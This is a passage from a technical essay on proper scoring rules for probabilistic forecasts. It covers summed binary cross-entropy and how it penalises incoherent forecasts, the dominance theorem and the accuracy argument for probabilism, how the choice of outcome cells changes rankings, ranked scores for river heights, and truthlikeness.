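A prosecutor who charges anyone whose probability of guilt exceeds 0.8 would have charged nobody before the evidence arrived, but now charges Dick, who is innocent. A prosecutor with a threshold of 0.4 would have charged both Dick and Harry, and now charges only Dick. The sum over cells adds up such mistakes and corrections over every threshold. Here, the mistakes about Dick add slightly more to the sum than the corrections about Tom and Harry remove. If the question is which of two detectives had the better theory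 of the crime, these mistakes and corrections are irrelevant and the log score gives the answer. The detective who ruled out Harry has a better log score than before.

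## Three reports that add up to more than one: how the sum penalises incoherence

Suppose someone asks a forecaster about the football match in three separate conversations. On Monday she gives the home win a probability of 0.6, on Tuesday she gives the draw 0.4, and on Wednesday she gives the away win 0.3. Each number looks reasonable by itself, but together her reports are incoherent, because exactly one of these results will happen and the probabilities add up to 1.3 instead of 1.

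The log score is proper only if reports are required to add up to 1. Without that requirement, nothing stops the forecaster from raising all three. If she reports 1 for every result, her log score is 0 whatever happens, which is the best possible score. Lewis and Fallis make the same point with two cells and the reports (1, 1).

Summed binary cross-entropy doesn't need the three reports to add up to one. Reporting 1 for all three results gives an infinite penalty, because two of them don't happen. The proof of strict propriety treated each cell separately and never used the total, so the true probabilities have the lowest expected penalty among all triples of numbers between 0 and 1, coherent or not.

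For any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast would receive a lower penalty whichever result occurs, not only on average. The forecaster can therefore improve her score without knowing anything more about football.

### One shift that helps in every outcome

The improvement is easiest to find in *log-odds*. The log-odds of a report p are ℓ = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at one half, positive above it and negative below it. If cell k is true, the summed penalty is −ln pₖ plus −ln(1 − pⱼ) for every other cell j. Adding and subtracting ln(1 − pₖ) turns this into

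−Σⱼ ln(1 − pⱼ) − ℓₖ,

where the sum now runs over all the cells, including k.

Add the same constant t to every cell's log-odds. The sum changes by an amount that doesn't depend on which cell is true, and −ℓₖ changes by −t for every k. The shift therefore raises or lowers the penalty by the same amount in every outcome. Since −ln(1 − p) rises at the rate p as the log-odds rise, the slope of the penalty with respect to t is

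Σⱼ pⱼ − 1.

If the reports add up to more than 1, lowering all their log-odds by the same amount reduces the penalty until the total reaches 1, and raising them does the same if the total starts below 1.

The forecaster's reports have odds of 1.5, 0.667 and 0.429. The shift that brings the total to 1 is t = −0.453, which multiplies each of these odds by 0.636 and gives the reports (0.488, 0.298, 0.214). The table compares these with the results of two other repairs, dividing each original report by 1.3 and subtracting 0.1 from each.

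| Reports | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.6, 0.4, 0.3) | 1.378 | 2.189 | 2.631 |
| Log-odds shifted (0.488, 0.298, 0.214) | 1.311 | 2.122 | 2.564 |
| Divided by the total (0.462, 0.308, 0.231) | 1.403 | 2.060 | 2.453 |
| Reduced by 0.1 each (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.273 | 2.120 | 2.659 |

The shift lowers her loss by 0.067 in every column. Dividing by the total, the most familiar way to normalise, raises her loss if the home side wins, because it lowers her report for the home win by 0.138, while the shift lowers it by only 0.112. Subtracting 0.1 from each report raises her loss if the away side wins.

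Either of these repairs can be reasonable. If the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), dividing lowers her expected penalty from 1.872 to 1.810, and the shift lowers it to 1.805. The shift lowers it by the same 0.067 whatever the true probabilities are, but the reduction from dividing depends on them.

### The general theorem

One forecast *dominates* another if its penalty is lower in every possible outcome. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, studied forecasts for any finite list of events, where the total penalty is the sum of the penalties that a continuous, strictly proper rule for yes-or-no events gives each report. They proved that every incoherent forecast is dominated by some coherent one, and that no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every outcome.

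The sum also penalises incoherence when the events do not form a partition. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.95 to heavy rain and 0.55 to rain of any kind, which is incoherent because heavy rain is rain. Predd and colleagues use these two numbers with squared error. Replacing both probabilities with 0.828, found by averaging their log-odds, lowers the summed binary cross-entropy by 0.272 if it rains heavily or stays dry, and by 1.644 if it rains lightly.

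Their proof has three parts. The first is Bruno de Finetti's description of coherence. If each possible outcome is written as a vector of ones and zeros, the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of these vectors. For three cells, the outcome vectors are three corners of a cube, and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The forecast (0.6, 0.4, 0.3) lies off this triangle.

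The second part turns penalties into something like distances. In Savage's recipe, the penalty for one event is the gap between a convex curve φ and its tangent at the report. The sum of these gaps is a *Bregman divergence*:

d(y, p) = Σᵢ [φ(yᵢ) − φ(pᵢ) − φ′(pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ)].

When y is an outcome vector, d is the forecaster's penalty, apart from any amount that depends only on the outcome. y can also be another forecast. For the Brier score, d is the squared distance between the two points. For binary cross-entropy, d is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences D(yᵢ, pᵢ), which is asymmetric and so isn't a true distance.

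The third part is *Bregman projection*. Let π be the coherent forecast with the smallest d(π, p). If we move from π a little way towards an outcome y, we remain among the coherent forecasts, so the divergence from p can't fall. Its slope at the start of the move is therefore zero or positive. That slope works out as d(y, p) − d(π, p) − d(y, π), and so

d(y, π) ≤ d(y, p) − d(π, p).

Replacing p with π therefore lowers the total loss by at least d(π, p), whichever outcome occurs, and d(π, p) is positive whenever p is incoherent. In the football example, d(π, p) is 0.067.

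The other half of the theorem follows from strict propriety. Suppose another forecast had a penalty no higher than that of a coherent forecast p in every outcome. Its expected penalty, with p as the true probabilities, would also be no higher than p's, which strict propriety rules out.

Reports of exactly 0 or 1 need an extra step, because their log-odds are infinite. The reports (1, 0.3, 0.2) have a penalty of 0.580 if the home side wins and an infinite penalty otherwise. The coherent forecast (1, 0, 0) has zero penalty if the home side wins, but its penalty is also infinite in the other two cases. Predd and colleagues fix this by giving the neglected outcomes a little probability. The forecast (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), for example, has a penalty of 0.434 if the home side wins and a finite penalty otherwise, so it dominates (1, 0.3, 0.2).

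### A different repair for each score

For a partition, minimising d(π, p) while holding the total at 1 gives the condition

φ′(πᵢ) = φ′(pᵢ) + t,

with the same t in every cell, provided that all the resulting reports lie between 0 and 1. The slope φ′ for binary cross-entropy is the log-odds, hence the shift. For the Brier score the slope is 2p, so the repair subtracts the same amount from every report. It changes (0.6, 0.4, 0.3) into (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and lowers the Brier score by 0.03 in every outcome.

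Dividing by the total is the right correction when the slope is ln p, as it is for MacKay's earthquake rule. Nielsen, in *On the Best Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, applies the same penalty to lists of events and calls it the enhanced log score. Over a partition, it is the log score plus the total of the reports, so a forecaster can no longer gain by reporting 1 everywhere. Under this rule, dividing the three football reports by 1.3 lowers the penalty by 0.3 − ln 1.3 = 0.038, whichever result occurs.

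*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), which is about combining several people's beliefs when some of them are incoherent, gives this guarantee as the reason for repairing an incoherent forecast with the same divergence that measures its accuracy. A repair chosen on other grounds may work well on average, but it doesn't have this guarantee.

### From sure losses to squared errors

De Finetti reached domination through betting. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, describe two tests he proposed in his *Theory of Probability*. The first treats each report as a price at which the forecaster will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. Our forecaster would pay a total of 1.30 for one ticket on each of the three results. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she is certain to lose 0.30.

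De Finetti had misgivings about this test. The opponent decides which tickets to trade and whether to buy or sell them, so the forecaster might set her prices by guessing the opponent's opinions instead of stating her own. His second test has no opponent. It gives each report a squared-error penalty, and a set of reports fails if some other set would have a lower total penalty in every outcome.

De Finetti showed by a geometric argument that the two tests reject the same forecasts. For any point outside the triangle, the nearest point of the triangle is closer to all three corners. Predd and colleagues later generalised this argument. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) credits de Finetti with the theorem for the Brier score and Predd and colleagues with the extension.

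In 1982, Dennis Lindley showed that, for a broad class of scores, a forecast is undominated exactly when a certain transformation of its numbers is coherent. Predd and colleagues objected that the transformation makes the result hard to interpret. They avoided it by requiring the score to be proper.

### Scores that are not sums

Adding penalties event by event is convenient but may not measure accuracy correctly. In *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Pruss imagines two people guessing Bob's age. Alice gives 77 a probability of 0.9 and 78 a probability of 0.1. Darin does the same with 27 and 28. They agree about every other event, including "27, 28, 77 or 78", which makes their beliefs incoherent. Alice seems nearer the truth if Bob is 76, and Darin does if Bob is 26. But the four ages on which they disagree are false in both cases, so the difference between their penalties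 is the same under any additive score.

In *Accuracy-first epistemology without additivity*, Pettigrew (2021) claimed that the theorem holds without additivity. The claim was right, but Nielsen found several mistakes in the proof. In one, Pettigrew inferred from the shape of the divergence that a nearest coherent forecast exists, but a function can curve upwards everywhere on an interval and still have no lowest point, if it approaches its lower limit at one end and jumps up there. The last step also fails when penalties are infinite, because subtracting a positive amount from infinity doesn't make it smaller.

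Nielsen gave a correct proof with slightly weaker assumptions. It allows coherent forecasts to tie in expected penalty, as long as every incoherent forecast does strictly worse, and it requires the scoring rule to be continuous only on coherent forecasts. At about the same time, Pruss found a different, geometric proof, given in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (2021).

Pruss's approach shows what continuity contributes. It represents each forecast's penalties as a point, with one axis for each outcome. Strict propriety implies that an incoherent forecast's point lies above some *mixture* of coherent forecasts' points on every axis. The mixture gives the average penalties from choosing between those coherent forecasts at random. If the penalties are continuous, the coherent points form a surface without gaps, and some single forecast on it does at least as well as the mixture. If the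 penalties are discontinuous, the surface can have a gap where that forecast would be.

Schervish and colleagues give the example of a strictly proper rule that adds 0.5 to the squared error for each true event with a report of one half or less and each false event with a report above one half. With two cells, the incoherent reports (0.6, 0.7) have a total penalty of 1.15 if the first cell is true and 0.95 if the second is. The coherent forecast (0.5, 0.5) has a penalty of 1 in both cases, so it has a higher penalty than the incoherent reports when the second cell is true. Every other coherent forecast has a penalty above 1.5 in one of the two cases, because both of its reports are then on the wrong side of one half.

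No coherent forecast therefore dominates (0.6, 0.7), although the incoherent forecast (0.55, 0.65) does. Choosing at random between coherent forecasts also dominates it in expectation. Reporting (0.51, 0.49) with probability 0.4 and (0.49, 0.51) otherwise gives expected penalties of 1.104 and 0.896 in the two outcomes. This example settled a question that Predd and colleagues had left open, and Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, later identified exactly which discontinuities prevent coherent forecasts from dominating every incoherent one. Summed binary cross-entropy is continuous, even where it becomes infinite, so it avoids this problem.

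### Should beliefs be probabilities?

The theorem matters in practice to anyone graded by summed binary cross-entropy, because it shows that incoherent reports lose points needlessly. Philosophers also use it to argue for *probabilism*, the thesis that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the probability axioms. The accuracy argument for probabilism, which James Joyce put forward in 1998, starts from the premise that it is irrational to hold beliefs when some alternative is certain to be more accurate. If a continuous, strictly proper score measures accuracy, the theorem implies that incoherent beliefs always have such an alternative, so they are irrational. The argument doesn't involve bets, so it also applies to people who never gamble or don't care about money.

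Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, replies that the choice of score already contains the conclusion. If we replace the square in the Brier score with another power n, the score still rewards high reports for truths and low ones for falsehoods, but with three or more cells, only n = 2 favours probabilities. If a forecaster gives three cells equal reports, the best report under the cube is 0.414 for each, for a total of 1.24. With the power 1.5 it is 0.2 for each, for a total of 0.6. Even n = 2.01 moves the best total to about 1.005. Under absolute error, reporting 0 for all three cells gives a penalty of 1 whichever cell is true, while the coherent report of one third for each gives 4/3, so an incoherent forecast dominates a coherent one.

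Strictly proper scores are also rare among possible scores. Once we fix the penalty for a false event, propriety determines the penalty for a true one, up to a constant. For instance, if the penalty for a false event is −ln(1 − p), the penalty for a true one must be −ln p plus a constant. Norton thinks tuning scores this finely is harmless for eliciting probabilities that people already have, but circular for proving that they should have probabilities.

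He adds that strictly proper scores reward an incoherent person for lying. Our forecaster believes (0.6, 0.4, 0.3). If she weights the three possible penalties by these numbers, the home-win cell gets a weight of 0.6 for and 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 against, so her best report for it is 0.6/1.3 = 0.462. If she instead weighs 0.6 against 1 − 0.6, her best report is 0.6. Incoherent beliefs don't determine a single expected penalty, so whether the score rewards her for lying depends on which calculation she uses. Under the first, she should divide each of her beliefs by their total, 1.3, but if the home side won, this would leave her worse off than reporting what she believes.

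Defenders of the argument need a reason for strict propriety that doesn't presuppose probabilism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* sets out several candidates. Joyce argues from known chances. If someone knows only that a die is fair, the one rational response is to believe each face to degree 1/6. Any coherent set of beliefs could match known chances, so a good score shouldn't make any of them inferior to a rival. Alan Hájek objects that some beliefs, such as those about chances themselves, may not correspond to any possible chances. Norton objects, more fundamentally, that the demand sounds modest because it requires only that a score allow probabilities, but any score that satisfies it rules out everything else.

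Another candidate is a calibration test that Robert Williams and Richard Pettigrew took from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. If a person must give the same report for every event on a list, the most accurate report should be the share of those events that are true. With one true cell out of three, that share is 1/3, which rules out the cube because its best report is 0.414. Among additive and continuous scores, exactly the strictly proper ones pass this test. The test uses neither expectations nor coherence, so it answers Norton better than the argument from chances does. A sceptic could still ask why shares, which obey the probability axioms, should be the standard for belief.

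Averaging a person's losses from decisions over many thresholds also leads to strictly proper scores. This derivation doesn't require her reports on different cells to add up to one, but it assumes that she acts on each report by weighing p against 1 − p, and so assumes coherence between an event and its negation.

Norton also argues that any proof of probabilism must have premises at least as strong as its conclusion. That is true of every valid proof, so it is an objection only if someone who doubts the conclusion has no reason to accept the premises. Pruss tests this by imagining a doubter who regards some incoherent beliefs as rational and has a method for making decisions with them that avoids sure losses.

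The usual case for propriety is that a rational person shouldn't expect other beliefs to be more accurate than her own, since she would then have to change her mind without new evidence. Pruss's doubter can accept this and apply it to every set of beliefs she considers rational, including incoherent ones. But if a coherent forecast dominates her beliefs, her own decision method would require her to switch to it. No score can satisfy her version of propriety and also yield the theorem, so she has a principled reason to reject one of the theorem's other conditions. Pruss concludes that current accuracy arguments provide "some evidence for probabilism, but not very much".

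## Two cities and a river: how the choice of cells changes the score

A football match has three fixed results, but for most questions someone has to choose the list of possible outcomes. They can treat tomorrow's weather in two cities as two yes-or-no questions or as one question with four answers, and they can divide a river's height into any number of bands. Whichever list they choose, forecasters get their best expected score under binary cross-entropy by reporting the probabilities they believe, but the choice can change which of two forecasters scores better.

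### Rain in New York and Tokyo

McCutcheon gives an example with two forecasters, here called Nora and Theo. They agree that rain in New York and rain in Tokyo are independent. Nora gives each a probability of 1/2, while Theo gives New York 1/3 and Tokyo 4/5. It rains in both cities.

| Method | Nora | Theo | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy on the two city questions | 1.386 | 1.322 | Theo |
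| Log score on the four joint outcomes | 1.386 | 1.322 | Theo |
| Binary cross-entropy summed over the four joint outcomes | 2.249 | 2.296 | Nora |
| Brier score on the two city questions (one square each) | 0.500 | 0.484 | Theo |
| Brier score on the four joint outcomes | 0.750 | 0.844 | Nora |

McCutcheon calculated the two Brier rows as part of his case against the Brier score. Summed binary cross-entropy produces the same reversal, and the separate cells show where the reversal comes from.

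| Cell | Nora's report | Theo's report | Nora's penalty | Theo's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in both (true) | 1/4 | 4/15 | 1.386 | 1.322 |
| New York only | 1/4 | 1/15 | 0.288 | 0.069 |
| Tokyo only | 1/4 | 8/15 | 0.288 | 0.762 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 2/15 | 0.288 | 0.143 |

Theo has the lower penalty on three of the four cells, but his total penalty is higher because he gave 8/15 to rain in Tokyo only, which didn't happen. On the two city questions, that 8/15 raises his penalty for New York but lowers it for Tokyo.

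If Theo's probabilities were the true ones, his expected penalty would be no higher than Nora's under any of the five methods, and the same goes for Nora. So the reversal gives neither of them a reason to misreport. It does matter to anyone using the scores to decide which of them is the better forecaster.

### One question at a time

The log score gave the same numbers for the two city questions as for the four joint outcomes because of the chain rule of probability. The probability of rain in both cities is the probability of rain in New York times the probability of rain in Tokyo given rain in New York. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

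−ln P(both) = −ln P(New York) − ln P(Tokyo | New York).

Each term on the right is the binary cross-entropy of one yes-or-no question, and the same is true when an answer is no.

The same works for any partition. Suppose we ask a forecaster yes-or-no questions, tell her each answer before asking the next, and stop when only one cell is left. The probabilities she gave to the actual answers multiply to her original probability for the true cell, so the binary cross-entropies add up to her log score, whichever questions we ask and in whatever order. In the football match with reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), suppose the result is a draw. The question "Is it a home win?" contributes −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Once she knows that it isn't, her probability for a draw is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so asking "Is it a draw?" adds −ln 0.6 = 0.511. The total is 1.204, which equals her log score, −ln 0.3.

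Summed binary cross-entropy also scores answers to yes-or-no questions, but the forecaster answers all of them before learning anything. Her draw cell therefore adds −ln 0.3, not −ln 0.6, even though about half of that surprise was that the home side didn't win, which the home-win cell already counted. This double counting is why the sum came to 2.120.

Under the Brier score, even the choice of successive questions matters. McCutcheon supposes that one first asks whether New York and Tokyo will have the same weather and then, after learning that they did, whether it rained in New York. Theo's probabilities for the actual answers are 2/5 and 2/3, so his squared errors add up to 0.471 instead of the 0.484 he got city by city. A third forecaster who gives 1/2 for New York and 0.52 for Tokyo scores 0.480 either way, so she beats Theo city by city but loses to him on McCutcheon's questions. With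 binary cross-entropy, he scores 1.322 and she scores 1.347 on both sets of questions.

Smith and Bickel (2020) studied this problem for forecasts of several uncertain quantities in *Additive Scoring Rules for Discrete Sample Spaces*. They found that some common rules rank forecasters differently depending on whether one adds up the separate scores or scores the joint forecast. They looked for strictly proper rules that score a joint forecast as a sum of scores for its parts, and proved that the log score is the only *strongly additive* one.

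A rule that grades the whole forecast and every step in the same way must be the logarithm. If cell k is the true one and the first question is "Is it k?", the answer is yes and no questions remain, so the total penalty can depend only on pₖ. The rule is therefore local, and with three or more cells only the log score is both local and strictly proper.

The chain rule needs the second probability to be conditional on the first answer. Nora and Theo could skip this because they thought the cities were independent. Suppose instead that two villages share a valley, and that it rains in both or in neither, with equal probability. Someone who knows this and someone who thinks the villages are independent will both report 1/2 for each village, so each gets a total penalty of 1.386 if we grade the villages separately. If we tell them whether it rained in the first village before asking about the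 second, the person who knows the villages share their weather gets a total penalty of 0.693, while the other still gets 1.386.

*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) calls a sum of scores for separate variables a *composite score*. Such a sum is always proper if its parts are, but strictly proper only if the parts are strictly proper and the separate forecasts determine the joint one. The separate forecasts for the valley don't determine the joint forecast, so the sum of their scores is not strictly proper.

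The chain rule also makes McCutcheon's 64-player knockout tournament manageable. Nobody could write down a probability for each of its 2⁶³ possible outcomes, but there are only 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63 matches. Before each round, a forecaster can learn who won the previous matches and give a probability for each new one. McCutcheon assumes, for simplicity, that the matches within a round are independent given the earlier results. The forecaster must also learn nothing between rounds except who won. Her 63 binary cross-entropies then add up to the log score for the whole tournament. If she gave the winner of every match a probability of 0.7, the total is 22.5, so her probability for what actually happened was about one in 5.7 billion.

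### Weighting and splitting cells

Someone who cares more about some cells than others can give each cell a weight λᵢ and grade forecasts by

Σᵢ λᵢ × (binary cross-entropy of cell i).

If every weight is positive, the weighted score is strictly proper, because each term is still lowest only at pᵢ = qᵢ. But the weights can change the ranking. If "Tokyo only" counts half as much as the other cells, Theo's weighted penalty is 1.915 and Nora's is 2.105, so he now beats her. He does so for any weight below about 0.90 on that cell.

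The scorer has to fix the weights before the outcome is known, and they can't depend on it. Suppose a rain forecast counts three times as much on wet days as on dry ones. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.25, her expected penalty for reporting p is −0.75 ln p − 0.75 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5. The rule is no longer proper, because her best report differs from her belief.

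Splitting a cell into smaller ones also changes its weight in the score, even if everyone agrees about the split. Suppose we toss a fair coin in a third city and split each of the four weather outcomes into "with heads" and "with tails". Nora and Theo both halve all their probabilities. Their weather forecasts haven't changed, but Nora's summed penalty is now 3.014 and Theo's is 2.984, so Theo wins with eight cells, though Nora won with four. Theo also wins with only two cells, "rain in both" and "anything else", because the summed penalty is then twice the log score.

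Under the Brier score, splitting a cell into n equal parts divides its weight by n. If the cell has report p and is false, its parts contribute n × (p/n)² = p²/n in total. If it is true, they contribute (1 − p)²/n plus a constant. Splitting all four weather outcomes with a coin reduces their weights equally, so Nora stays ahead of Theo on the Brier score however many coins we toss.

With binary cross-entropy, the reduction depends on the report. A false cell in n equal parts costs −n ln(1 − p/n), whose slope is n/(n − p). In terms of the decisions people base on forecasts, the weight on those with threshold c changes from 1/(c(1 − c)) to

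n/(c(n − c)).

For n = 2, the new weight is almost the same as the old one near c = 0, two thirds of it at c = 0.5, and less than a fifth of it at c = 0.9. Splitting a cell therefore lowers the penalty for being confidently wrong about the cell as a whole. This helped Theo, whose 8/15 on "Tokyo only" became two reports of 4/15.

As n grows, the weight approaches 1/c, which is the weight in MacKay's earthquake rule. Summed over a partition, that rule equals the log score plus 1, so summed binary cross-entropy should approach this value as we keep splitting every cell.

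The sum exceeds the log score by the terms −ln(1 − pⱼ) for the false cells. For any x between 0 and 1, −ln(1 − x) lies between x and x/(1 − x). If m is the largest probability on a false cell, these terms therefore add up to at least 1 − pₖ and at most (1 − pₖ)/(1 − m), and both bounds approach 1 as all the probabilities shrink. When the probabilities are all equal, the terms add up to 0.863 for four cells, 0.948 for ten and 0.9995 for a thousand. For the tennis-style knockout, adding 1 to the total log score of the 63 matches gives the sum over all 2⁶³ outcomes to many decimal places.

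Having many cells isn't enough to bring the total penalty on the false cells down to about 1, because the probability on each one must also be small. If someone puts 0.5 on one false cell and spreads the rest thinly over a million others, the penalty is about 0.693 + 0.5 = 1.193.

### Bands of river height

None of these sums depends on the order of the cells. This seems wrong when the cells are river levels. Suppose a river authority divides the possible levels into four bands, from lowest to highest, and the river stays in the lowest. Rosa's forecast was (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) and Sam's was (0.5, 0.05, 0.15, 0.3). Sam gave the highest band, a severe flood, six times the probability Rosa did. But both have a log score of 0.693, a summed binary cross-entropy of 1.264 and a Brier score of 0.365, because they put the same probability on the true band and the same three probabilities, in a different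 order, on the other bands.

The difference appears if we ask about the marks between the bands. Will the river rise above the first mark, the second, the third?

| | Rosa's report | Sam's report | Rosa's penalty | Sam's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the first mark | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Above the second mark | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.223 | 0.598 |
| Above the third mark | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.051 | 0.357 |
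| Total | | | 0.968 | 1.648 |

The total is strictly proper because each of the three penalties is lowest, on average, at the true probability of exceeding its mark, and the three probabilities determine those of the four bands by subtraction. The scoringrules documentation calls this sum the *ranked logarithmic score*. It suits river forecasts well because people's decisions depend on marks. The riverside path closes at one mark and the campsite is cleared at a higher one, and Sam's forecast would have led more people to take precautions they didn't need.

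Squared errors at the same marks give the much better-known *ranked probability score*, which dates from 1969. Kook, Götschi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Interpretable Ensembles*, describe it as a sum of cumulative Brier scores. Rosa scores 0.2925 and Sam 0.5425. (Many authors divide by the number of marks, which changes nothing but the scale.)

Under the Brier score, Rosa and Sam would still do best, on average, by reporting honestly, and the tie between them is reasonable if nobody cares how high the water gets once it leaves the lowest band. A guide to scoring rules on the Alignment Forum therefore goes too far in calling the Brier score "inappropriate" for ordered outcomes with three or more values.

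The order of the cells isn't always worth using. In football, a draw lies between a home win and an away win, so analysts often apply the ranked probability score to matches. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against this practice. Three ordered results have two marks between them. The first separates a home win from the other two results, and the second separates an away win from the other two. The ranked score is therefore the sum over cells without the draw's term. This would suit someone who thinks a draw is half a win, but a gambler who backed the home side loses the same stake on a draw as on a defeat.

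The ranked probability score can also be written as the average distance between the forecast and the true band, minus half the average distance between two bands drawn independently from the forecast. This form explains how the score measures distance. Rosa's average distance from the lowest band is 0.3 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.75, and the second term is 0.4575, so her score is 0.2925.

The second term is needed to make the score proper, even though it seems to reward vagueness. If the penalty were only the average distance, a forecaster would do best to put all her probability on her median band. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports two complaints about the ranked probability score, that its penalty grows only linearly with distance and that it favours symmetric forecasts. It presents a replacement by Galdran that amounts to squaring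 the average distance. Suppose there are three equally likely bands. Under the replacement, before any rescaling, an honest forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.815, while one who claims certainty in the middle band has 0.667. The replacement is therefore also improper, and it is better to accept the original score's preference for symmetric forecasts.

If we make the bands narrower and narrower, the sum over marks becomes an integral over all heights x. Write F(x) for the reported probability that the river stays at or below x. The *continuous ranked probability score* is the integral of the squared error of F(x), taken over every x. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, proves that it is strictly proper by expanding the square. If G gives the true probabilities, the expected penalty is

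∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx.

The second integral doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only if F and G are the same. The penalty has the same unit as the heights. If the river reaches 3 metres, a forecast that spreads its probability evenly between 2 and 4 metres scores 0.167 metres, and a forecast of exactly 2 metres scores 1 metre.

Binary cross-entropy can replace the squared error. Tödter and Ahrens (2012), in *Generalization of information-based concepts in forecast verification*, extended the log score to continuous forecasts in this spirit and showed how to calculate the result exactly for ensembles, which are forecasts made up of many runs of a model. For the forecast between 2 and 4 metres, the logarithmic version is 0.614 when the river reaches 3 metres. But if the river reaches 4.5 metres, the penalty is infinite, because the forecaster gave zero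 probability to its rising above 4 metres. An ensemble whose probabilities are simply the shares of its runs would regularly receive infinite penalties. Even if the real river behaved exactly like one more run, it would fall outside the range of 52 runs about 2 times in 53.

The integral can also have weights. The scoringrules documentation describes a version that counts only heights above some level, for users who care about floods but not low water.

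### Which falsehoods are nearer the truth?

Philosophers have the same problem with theories. Someone who believes the Sun has seven planets seems closer to the truth than someone who believes it has one. Philosophers call this closeness *truthlikeness* or *verisimilitude*, and they disagree about whether a proper scoring rule can reflect it.

Scoring people on every proposition they have an opinion about does not reward false answers for being closer to the truth, as Schoenfield (2022) explains in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*. Suppose there are eight planets. Someone who believes there are seven is right that there are at least six, and someone who believes there is one is wrong about that. But the believer in one is right that the number is either one or eight, and the believer in seven is wrong. Over all possible propositions, the two are right equally often. With n possible answers there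 are 2ⁿ sets of answers, each corresponding to a proposition, and any false answer agrees with the true one about the sets that contain both or neither, which are always half of the total.

So one has to give some propositions more weight than others. The ranked scores give weight to threshold propositions, such as "at least six planets" and "above the second mark", and none to "one or eight".

Dunn recommends such weights in general and thinks the interests of the forecaster or the grader should determine them. His example is an evening that turns out both rainy and windy. A forecaster starts with 0.1 for rain and wind, and 0.3 each for rain only, wind only and neither. She then rules out "neither" and scales up the rest in proportion, which raises her probabilities for rain and for wind from 0.4 to 0.57. If the questions that matter are whether it rains and whether it is windy, her binary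 cross-entropy falls from 1.83 to 1.12. But if the question is whether rain and wind either both occur or both fail to occur, her probability for "yes" drops from 0.4 to 0.14, and her binary cross-entropy rises from 0.92 to 1.95.

In another of Dunn's cases, three propositions A, B and C are all true. Someone assigns a probability of about 0.8 to the possibility that only A is false and 0.19 to the possibility that only A is true. She then learns that A is true, and her probabilities for B and C both fall from about 0.81 to 0.03. Her log score on the joint outcome improves from 5.8 to 4.2, but the sum of her binary cross-entropies for A, B and C rises from 2.0 to 7.0. Dunn says that this person has become less accurate, because the possibility she ruled out was mostly true. She is plainly less accurate on those three questions, even though what she learned was correct.

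Oddie, in *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, argued that weights can't solve the problem. He proposed a principle called *Proximity*: if someone has spread her probability over several answers, moving all of it to the one nearest the truth can't make her less accurate. He proved that Proximity conflicts with propriety, and concluded that the proper scores philosophers use to argue for probabilism don't measure accuracy.

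The same conflict arises in Oddie's own example, in which tomorrow will be hot or cold and rainy or dry. It turns out hot and rainy. "Hot and dry" and "cold and rainy" are each wrong about one thing, so they are equally near the truth. Suppose Vera gives each of them probability 1/2. By Proximity, someone certain of either one is at least as accurate as Vera.

We can now grade all three with any weighted sum of strictly proper penalties that treats truth and falsity alike and gives zero penalty for certainty in a truth. If the two certain people agree about a proposition, Vera agrees with them, so all three get the same penalty. If they disagree, one is right, the other is wrong, and Vera has said 1/2, so her penalty is below the average of theirs, for the same reason as in Lewis and Fallis's proof about Elimination. So if at least one proposition on which they disagree has positive weight,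 Vera's total is below the average of their totals, and at least one of them has a higher total than she does.

Dunn and Schoenfield both accept the proof and reject Proximity. Dunn's reason, as in the detective's case, is that firm belief in one falsehood is worse than suspended judgement. Schoenfield treats how evenly someone spreads her probability over falsehoods as a separate component of accuracy, alongside truthlikeness and the probability given to the truth. This reply is sensible because the preference for even spreading comes from propriety itself and does not depend on how one measures distance. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, also argues that one account can cover both truthlikeness and the accuracy of probabilities.

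Schoenfield's replacement for Proximity compares only probabilities that are equally spread out. If two people's probabilities differ only in that the numbers on two false answers are swapped, the person with the larger number on the nearer answer should count as more accurate. Rosa and Sam differ in this way. Schoenfield requires this only when the farther answer gets wrong everything the nearer one does and something else too. She shows that a weighted Brier score can satisfy this requirement.

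Without that restriction, the ranked scores can fail. Take five bands with the middle one true, and compare (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0) with (0.5, 0, 0.2, 0, 0.3). The 0.3 is one band away from the truth in the first forecast and two bands away in the second, but the first forecast has the worse total over the four marks, 2.303 against 2.100. The first forecaster put 0.8 on the bands below the true one, so anyone who relied on her forecast at the mark just below the true band was badly misled. If people's decisions depend on the marks, the second forecast was less harmful.

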